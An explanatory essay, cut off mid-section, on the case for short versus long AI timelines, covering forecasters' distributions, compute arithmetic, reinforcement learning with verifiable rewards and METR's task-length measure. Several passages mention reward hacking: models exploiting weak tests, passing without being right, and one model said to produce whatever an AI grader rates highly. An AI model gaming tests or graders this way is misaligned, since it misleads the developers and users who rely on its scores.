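# Short and long timelines for transformative AI: the strongest case for each

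## What each side predicts, and in what terms

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Forecasters with short timelines expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, while those with long timelines expect this to take decades. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a long timeline could mean there was no sign that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. But many people with long timelines now talk of ten or twenty years, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

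Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have disagreed in public since 2023 about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind and used to work at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In November 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked them how likely it is that AI systems will soon speed up AI research so much that they become more competent than any human expert (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 above 50%. Erdil put it at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even Erdil's figure is high enough to call for a plan.

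The case for short timelines starts from recent progress. Companies have improved AI mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and they have since added a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. AI quickly became good at mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning, which many people had considered the highest forms of intelligence. AI research resembles those fields because so much of it consists of writing code and improving a number that a computer can check. AI may therefore become very good at AI research while it is still weak at other tasks, and researchers could then use it to fix those weaknesses. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence (AI better than people at practically everything) by 2030. He concedes that current models are worse than people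 at almost everything, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot work as his video editor. But GPT-6 is also far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he thinks automated research could produce an advance of that size in a single year.

People with long timelines accept most of this record but conclude less from it. Mathematicians are a very small part of any economy, and most jobs depend on abilities that seem unimpressive because nearly everybody has them, such as carrying a plan through, noticing that it has gone wrong, and doing simple things reliably. In a March 2025 recorded conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, Erdil argued that AI had improved far more slowly at these than at mathematics. He added that they are probably harder to build, since evolution has spent so long refining them. He sees mathematics as one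 input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, and automating it leaves the rest in place. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses newer evidence, OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. He argues that real work is messier than the benchmarks, that AI completes much shorter stretches of it than influential forecasts projected, and that the gap is growing.

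### How a model learns and runs

Both arguments depend on how companies build language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that store everything the model learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

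Training is the search for good weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Patel points out that progress at this stage is unusually easy to measure, because researchers can check the model's error on text they held back from training.

Engineers count the cost in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

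training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens),

so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ in this example. That second cost is inference compute. It is tiny by comparison for one token, but it recurs with every use, and a model that reasons at length before it answers may go through many thousands of tokens on one question. Developers can therefore buy better answers in two ways, by training a better model or by letting an existing one work for longer.

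Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to make the steps behind the better attempts more likely. If a program can do the scoring, as with numerical answers or code that has to pass tests, this training can run at enormous scale without human graders. No such program exists for judging how well an interview has been edited.

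Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Whatever the model learns on a job has to fit into its context window, which is the text and other input it can attend to at one time, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own earlier output. A new session starts with an empty window and the same weights. A human employee retains much of what they learn in their first six months on a job, and much of the case for long timelines rests on this difference.

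### The choice of event

A date means little without the event that goes with it, and forecasters use at least four kinds of event.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the next few years, predicted that the effect of superhuman AI would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution within a decade. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, uses rougher markers. He counts AI as transformative if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

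AGI, or artificial general intelligence, refers to what a system can do rather than to what happens afterwards. Loosely, it means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, but no definition is accepted by everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the definition used by forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It includes robotics, which lags behind, but omits long stretches of independent work and original scientific insight. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

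Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI for years, suspects that loose use of "AGI" hides much of the real disagreement. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she observes that people who expect AGI in a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it. She thinks many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but a transformed world only much later. Some of them see AGI as the next invention that keeps rich economies growing at 2% a year for a while longer. They could give the same year for AGI as someone who expects godlike machines by 2030.

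Full automation of remote work is a narrower target, reached when AI can do every job that a person can do from a computer, at competitive cost. It doesn't require robots, but covering every such job is a high bar. When Erdil discussed this milestone with Barnett, he raised the bar further by counting any job that someone could in principle do remotely, whether or not anyone does so today. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had used a less demanding definition, AI able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that has compared several researchers' dates over time, chose one less demanding still, that AI can do *most* purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

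The last kind of event is economic growth. Frontier economies grow at about 2% a year, which doubles output in 35 years. At 5%, output doubles in about 14 years, and several countries have sustained that rate while catching up with richer ones. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years, and no country has grown that fast for a decade. Whether a rate between 5% and 30% seems plausible depends heavily on who is judging it. In a later Epoch AI podcast, researchers who projected 10% growth by 2035 joked that economists would call them insane for going so high and AI people would call them insane for stopping there.

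Barnett's forecasts show how much the growth threshold can change a predicted date, even for one person with one view of the technology. In March 2025, his median was 10 to 15 years away for growth above 5%, and about 20 years, perhaps slightly more, for growth above 30%. The second date was later because he doubted that AI capabilities would be enough to produce 30% growth. His median for the capabilities themselves was also 10 to 15 years or less, but he was only 70–80% sure that growth would pass 30% given AI as good as people at everything.

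Doubt about whether sufficiently capable AI would bring 30% growth can push the median date for that growth back by years. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that such AI exists by year *t*, and *q* the chance that it brings 30% growth. Ignoring any delay between the two, the probability of 30% growth by year *t* is *q* × *F*(*t*). This reaches 50% only when *F*(*t*) = 0.5/*q*, which is 63% for *q* = 0.8 and 71% for *q* = 0.7. Because timelines have long tails on the late side, *F*(*t*) can easily take most of a decade to rise from 50% to 63% or 71%.

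Erdil gave two estimates in the same conversation: about 30 years until AI could do any remote job, and about 35 until growth exceeds 5%. A casual reader of Barnett's figures might expect the reverse order, taking 5% growth to be the easier milestone.

### Medians and whole distributions

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think transformative AI is 50% likely to have arrived. It doesn't show how widely their probability is spread across earlier and later dates, and for AI timelines that spread is very wide.

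Ord takes Kokotajlo as his example, using the forecast that Kokotajlo had published by early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but the probability that the event would have happened by then was only 27%. The median was 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so that one of the best-known advocates of short timelines gave a 10% chance to a wait of about 25 years or longer. Ord also sorts the same forecast by American presidential terms:

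| Presidential term | Probability that the event falls in it |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

Many newspapers reported the year in *AI 2027* as a flat prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because the probability distributions are lopsided, with a long tail of later dates.

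Erdil's distribution has the same general shape but is stretched toward later dates. His figures from November 2026 still imply a substantial probability for the near future. If the runaway improvement in AI research to which he gives a 10–20% chance would also bring full automation, his median of 2040 puts another 30 to 40 percentage points in the decade or so after 2029. Ord compared the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil and found that they overlap heavily despite their very different medians. He suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

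Ord thinks some of the dispute is an illusion, because claims that sound opposed can be compatible. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, about a 1 in 5 chance within five years, and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. This resolves only part of the dispute, since people who give the same event a 15% and a 55% chance by the same date still disagree, however much their distributions overlap later on.

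### Who holds which position now

In his November 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, but allows that it may take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as the need for vast amounts of data, to fade quickly. Patel summarizes this as an expectation of superintelligence next year, which sounds much firmer than "slightly more likely than not".

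Erdil's 2040 date is for what Patel calls "full automation". His earlier median of 2045, reported by Ord, was for full automation of remote work, so the two dates may not refer to quite the same thing. Although Erdil's timelines are labelled long, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He left Epoch AI to help start Mechanize, which Patel described, when he interviewed the founders, as a company that aims to automate all work.

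Several prominent people have forecasts closer to Kokotajlo's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development down. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes this figure from Patel's summary. Patel himself forecasts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, as cited in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, frames his forecast as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In February 2026 he gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and thought it likely within a few, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

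Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide recounts the interview in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis shares some views with each side. In April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, which is close to the list that people with long timelines give, but he evidently expects solutions soon. His forecast includes no test for when AGI has arrived and no probability, and he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. That is a reason to give his date less weight than a published distribution.

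The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists, economists and others, along with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the June 2026 results, defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

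These probabilities are conditional so, as in Barnett's arithmetic, they have to be multiplied by the chance that the condition holds, which has a median estimate of 80%. For someone who held all of these median views, the overall chance of AGI would be 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 50%) by 2050. It would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 63%, sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Such a demanding definition can explain part of the gap between the panel's forecast and that of Hassabis, whose "AGI" may be much less demanding. It explains much less of the gap with Kokotajlo's forecast. He gave a median of 2030 for AI as good as the *top* experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires at least as much ability.

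## Why reasoning fell to scaling, and whether the rest will follow

In his March 2025 conversation with Erdil for Epoch AI, Barnett put forward a simple argument that AI could soon do everything people can. He called it vague but thought it had some force. It has four premises:

1. Game playing, then language, then mathematics and reasoning each looked hard for machines, and each fell within a few years.
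2. The main cause was more compute.
3. Few domains of that kind remain. Barnett's candidates were agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without help), handling images and sound as well as text, and robotics.
4. Compute is still growing.

If all four hold, the remaining domains should also fall soon, though perhaps not very soon. Barnett counted three that fell in about ten years, which suggested to him that three or four more might take 10 to 15. To get an earlier date from the same argument, one has to show either that the domains will fall faster than before or that AI can transform the economy without some of them.

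### What has fallen so far

The evidence for the first premise has grown a lot since Barnett spoke. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly can't, even with a search engine. In 2023, GPT-4 did only a little better than guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored about 70%, roughly the experts' level, and its successor o3 soon exceeded it.

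Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two tests differed slightly, but errors in the old set can't explain most of such a large rise.

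ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles, chosen because people find them easy and language models found them hard. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed a score of 97.5% on the first version (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, also became outdated quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam and GPQA's best-known subset under "Legacy Evaluations", and the company uses a newer version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

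These tests all have known answers, but the progress extends to research. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

Game playing is the weakest of Barnett's three examples. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord recalls that DeepMind had hoped its Atari program could use what it learned from one game to help with others, but training on one game usually interfered with learning the next. DeepMind also had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Years after game playing had supposedly been solved, Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in Pokémon. AI can therefore pass the usual tests for a domain while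 much of that domain remains unsolved. This is less of a problem for language and mathematics, where a single model can handle nearly the full range of questions.

### How compute became reasoning

Scaled-up pre-training explains much of the progress in language. Mathematics and reasoning needed a further method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works on any task whose result a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as examples. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training reinforces the attempts that passed.

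A common version, called group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 16 attempts, with 512 problems in each of 200 rounds. Even this small academic run required about 1.6 million attempts.

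Reinforcement learning depends on good pre-training, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pre-training error consistently did better after reinforcement learning. The correlation between pre-training error and later performance ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest in the models that had received the most reinforcement learning.

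More compute also improves the results of the reinforcement learning itself. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same kind of scaling here as in pre-training. He said performance rises with the logarithm of training on a wide variety of tasks, not just mathematics contests, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same gain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead describes an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. One model's performance levelled off near 0.65, although a power-law curve fitted to the same run had put the ceiling at a perfect 1.0.

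These findings are compatible. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and a company that also improves its base model can raise the curve's ceiling before reaching it.

It is less clear whether this training creates new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. Cheng and colleagues measured how many problems a model could solve in one attempt and how many it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was that the model solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer across 1,024. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, one of their models improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In 12.7% of its answers, that model followed a line of reasoning absent from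 the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, although the base model might have produced it with more attempts.

If the training mostly strengthens abilities that models already have, it will succeed in a domain only once pre-training has given them at least some ability there. Erdil took a similar view of reasoning models in 2025, citing a difficult FrontierMath problem that one of OpenAI's models had solved. The model was not especially good at proving the individual steps, but it knew obscure results that few mathematicians would know and could combine them. Cheng and colleagues trained small models, with 12 and 14 billion weights, and far longer training may well add more.

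### What the next domain would cost

Erdil replied to Barnett by asking how much compute the earlier successes had needed. He estimated that compute had increased by about nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion, over slightly more than ten years. That increase brought success in three domains, an average of three orders of magnitude per domain.

At fivefold growth a year, compute gains log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 orders of magnitude annually, so a domain takes 3 / 0.7 ≈ 4.3 years. Two more would take about 9 years and three more about 13. Counting from the conversation in March 2025, the last of them would fall between late 2033 and early 2038. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

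| Assumption | Years per domain | Two more domains | Three more domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 4.3 | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 5.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Fivefold growth, but the nine orders of magnitude bought four domains | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Fivefold growth, plus a new fourfold gain a year from better algorithms | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Erdil himself concluded that the scaling left before 2030, a little over three orders of magnitude, might bring "one more thing". He doubted that this would be enough, and he expected growth in compute to slow afterwards. If that growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year at the end of 2030, scaling would take until about 2037 to bring two domains and until about 2047 to bring three.

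The last row of the table appeals to people with short timelines, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Erdil thought that Kokotajlo probably counted software progress as another fourfold gain every year, on top of the growth in hardware. But if algorithms improved at that rate during the previous decade too, each domain required about 5.6 orders of magnitude of combined hardware and software growth, rather than three. Dividing 5.6 by the faster combined growth rate gives 4.3 years per domain again. The past pace already includes steady algorithmic progress, so more progress at the same rate is not a reason to expect the future to go faster.

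Algorithmic progress does soften a slowdown in compute. If hardware growth fell to twofold a year but algorithms continued to gain fourfold, a domain would take about 6 years instead of 10. Barnett doubted even that, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Algorithmic progress has to accelerate to bring the dates forward substantially, which is why so much of the case for short timelines depends on AI doing AI research.

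The calculation also assumes, based on three examples, that every domain requires about the same resources. It is mainly useful for showing that the falling-domains argument implies a date in the 2030s even without assuming any acceleration.

### How many domains are left

Barnett's count of two or three may be far too low. Erdil objects that people notice a missing ability only once AI is good enough at other things for that ability to hold it back. Someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two problems were left. Researchers used to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that a machine that solved one could do everything else too, but this idea has not held up well. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used to ask what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Models learned to answer such questions and became more useful, but the economy did not change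 as one would expect if this had been the decisive gap.

Erdil therefore rejects the picture of AI growing up from toddler to student to professor. He thinks models solve one set of puzzles and then fail at others that a person would find no harder. His example came from the writer Colin Fraser, who gave models a row of numbered files, one of which contained a password. Opening a file cost money, and the instructions said that if a file was empty, all the files before it were empty too. The password had to be in the last file, because any empty file after it would break that rule. Even reasoning models in early 2025 opened files at random.

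Barnett replied that critics search through many tasks until they find one where the model looks stupid, and that developers then solve these tasks very quickly. He also thought the modest economic effect so far was only weak evidence that many gaps remain, because the abilities may be worth much more together than separately. If so, the effect will stay small until models have all of them. Erdil agreed that nobody can simply extrapolate the economic effect. But he thought the critics had a point, since a person with a model's knowledge would be far more useful than the model.

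In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published a test that measures how large this kind of gap is now. It has 544 elementary questions, chosen partly because it is surprising when a leading model gets them wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on one attempt. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and closely related questions, they averaged 85.8%.

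Occasional slips explain most of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions right in a row only 89% of the time. It is more telling that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This is at least consistent with Barnett's view that images are a separate domain.

Google's announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, contains some evidence for both men's views. Leading models had made significant progress on the test within six months, and Google was already asking the public for new everyday questions that the models still get wrong.

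### The view that key ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, thinks that counting domains is the wrong approach. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that general intelligence probably depends on deep ideas about how minds learn, comparable in importance to probability or gradient descent (the method by which developers adjust a model's weights). Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, but people probably have only some of them. He sees no reason to expect the rest to turn up by accident, even if nothing stands in the way.

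This leads him to reject a more careful version of the compute argument, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman observes that AI developers are now increasing compute by orders of magnitude much faster than in most of AI's history. If nobody knows how much compute is necessary, the chance of reaching that amount in any given year is now unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but says it requires *all* the necessary inputs to be growing. The number of people doing deep, original work on intelligence has grown much less than compute, and many insights have to come one after another, so extra people can't speed them up much.

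He also thinks that when a language model unexpectedly does something impressive, people should conclude both that the model is more intelligent than they thought and that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. People have drawn only the first conclusion. Someone who talks fluently about category theory almost certainly understands it, because people learn to talk that way by understanding the subject. The same inference is unsafe for a system trained on nearly everything people have written about it.

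He defines AGI as a system that can affect the world in the way that humanity has, and his median date for it is around 2075. He gives it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that. He offers these numbers reluctantly and says he has almost no idea how much understanding is still missing.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later written debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pressed another alignment researcher, who thought AGI more likely than not by about 2030, on what justified projecting past successes onto truly novel work. The researcher answered that AI companies have shown they can change methods when the old one reaches a limit. Pre-training on human text can reach roughly what people can write. Training on human ratings can go further, to what people can recognise as good, and verifiable rewards remove that limit too wherever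 a program can check the result. Companies made both changes within four years.

The opponent also denied that researchers need a complete theory of intelligence. He argued that they can fix weaknesses one at a time, trying again when they fail, and need to fix only enough for AI to start helping with the rest. As for the large amounts of data models require, he pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much language as a person encounters.

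Because GPT-2 is a very weak model, Benson-Tilsen thought the result showed that training on human amounts of data works much worse. He agreed that AI could speed up relevant research but thought it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two, because most researchers never have even one of the ideas that matter. He put the chance that the companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

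The progress of 2026 weakens part of Benson-Tilsen's case. Both debaters had treated poor performance on novel problems as a sign that something was missing, and his opponent's own example was that models attempting new theorems produced proofs with basic logical errors. That example is now out of date. Benson-Tilsen can answer that proving new theorems evidently requires less general intelligence than everyone supposed, but if he can give this answer after every success, no achievement short of AGI could count as evidence against his view.

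His point about data is stronger. Amodei, whose timelines are among the shortest, told Patel it is a "genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words and people don't. His guess, which could be right, is that this doesn't matter, because people start with brains that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random numbers. But even someone who takes the missing-ideas view seriously has to estimate how often researchers will find such ideas. Not knowing justifies a very wide range of dates, but hardly a figure as low as 4%.

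### Whether skill carries over to tasks that no program can check

The success of verifiable rewards doesn't show that scaling will work for the many valuable tasks that have no answer key. Amodei is 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and he attributes part of the remaining 10% to disasters such as a war over Taiwan. His only fundamental doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He is "almost sure" even about this work because, he says, Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't.

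Amodei bases his optimism on what happened with GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with what amounted to a crude regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why, in that case, companies pay so much for training environments that teach a model to use Slack or a web browser. Amodei replied that the aim is to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, as it was with web text.

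Patel also objected that people become good both at tasks that can be checked and at tasks that can't, so distinguishing between them suggests some doubt that models really generalise. Amodei conceded that failure would mean AI doing all the tasks that can be checked and many of the others, but never all of them.

Anthropic's evidence for generalization is not public, but academic researchers have tested whether small models generalize. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. One copy learned from mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers. Another learned from ordinary chat requests, with a second model, trained on human preferences, grading its replies.

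| Measure | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, graded replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The mathematics training carried over to chat, but it achieved less than half of what direct training did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, across many subjects, did not close the gap, reaching only 30.3%. Some of the improvement from 4.3% may also have come just from an untrained model learning to give complete answers.

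Transfer also depends on the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

These results don't settle what happens in models hundreds of times larger with far more varied training, and planning a mission to Mars is much harder than winning a chat comparison. But the chat column suggests another way short timelines could prove right. Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can train a model to act as the grader, and in this experiment, training with a model grader improved mathematics almost as much as training with an answer key.

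A learned grader can be wrong, and reinforcement learning will reward whatever the grader scores highly. Automatic checks have a milder form of the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model can exploit weak tests and pass without being right, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Human raters can at least tell which of two chat replies they prefer, but nobody can supply many judgements of ten-year research programmes.

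### How little a single reward teaches

Ord's more basic reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce narrow skills is that it gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction after every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A partly trained model can predict much of this from context, so Ord estimates that it gains at most about 3 bits per token for most of training.

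In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before receiving a pass or fail, which gives at most 1 bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. For a task that requires a million tokens, the figure is 0.000001, around a millionth of that for pre-training. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less efficient overall than pre-training.

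Even the single bit is a maximum, reached when the model passes half the time. If *p* is the chance of passing, the information in the result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 bits at *p* = 0.001. Patel made this point in extending Ord's argument. For most of its training on a hard skill, a model nearly always fails, so it pays for a very long attempt and then learns almost nothing from the result.

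Ord asks how reinforcement learning could have been so successful if this is right. His best guess is that it teaches a few things in great depth, while pre-training teaches a little about everything. Training GPT-3 or GPT-4 to predict text produced thousands of skills that the developer hadn't aimed for. Ord expects reinforcement learning to bring large gains on the tasks companies train for and small ones elsewhere. If so, a high score in mathematics is much weaker evidence of ability in other domains than it would have been in 2022.

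He cautions that the numbers are upper limits on what a model *could* learn, and that developers can get more out of each attempt by rewarding partial success. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on the web. Low efficiency by itself doesn't mean diminishing returns. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, it would need more compute, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same improvement. Returns get worse only if efficiency keeps falling, which may well happen as companies train on longer tasks that are still graded with a single pass or fail.

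A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's own benchmark results to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from a very low base, but Ord thinks they will soon be impractical. That would make the earlier estimate of three orders of magnitude per domain too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

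The models released since then fit Ord's expectation of depth without breadth fairly well. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most other feedback was also negative. But Zvi also writes that people had thought this problem was over, so earlier models must have been better at it. That points to a fault in how OpenAI trained this model more than to a limit of the method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised to make the next models easier to work with.

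## The growing length of tasks that AI can complete

Of the domains on Barnett's list, agency matters most for timelines because nearly every job requires it. Those who expect short timelines argue that AI is now mastering agency too, and their main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The model itself usually works several times faster.

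METR introduced the measure in March 2025 to explain why models could beat experts on examinations but couldn't reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents usually have the skill for each step but fail to string the steps together. How long a task takes a person was a good predictor of whether a model would complete it. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and seldom completed those that take more than about four hours.

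### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the model and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. The shortest tasks, such as spotting a suspicious file, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that runs on graphics chips, takes about eight hours.

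METR then puts the model in a harness with tools and runs it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. A program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which (*t*/*h*)ᵏ = 0.25.

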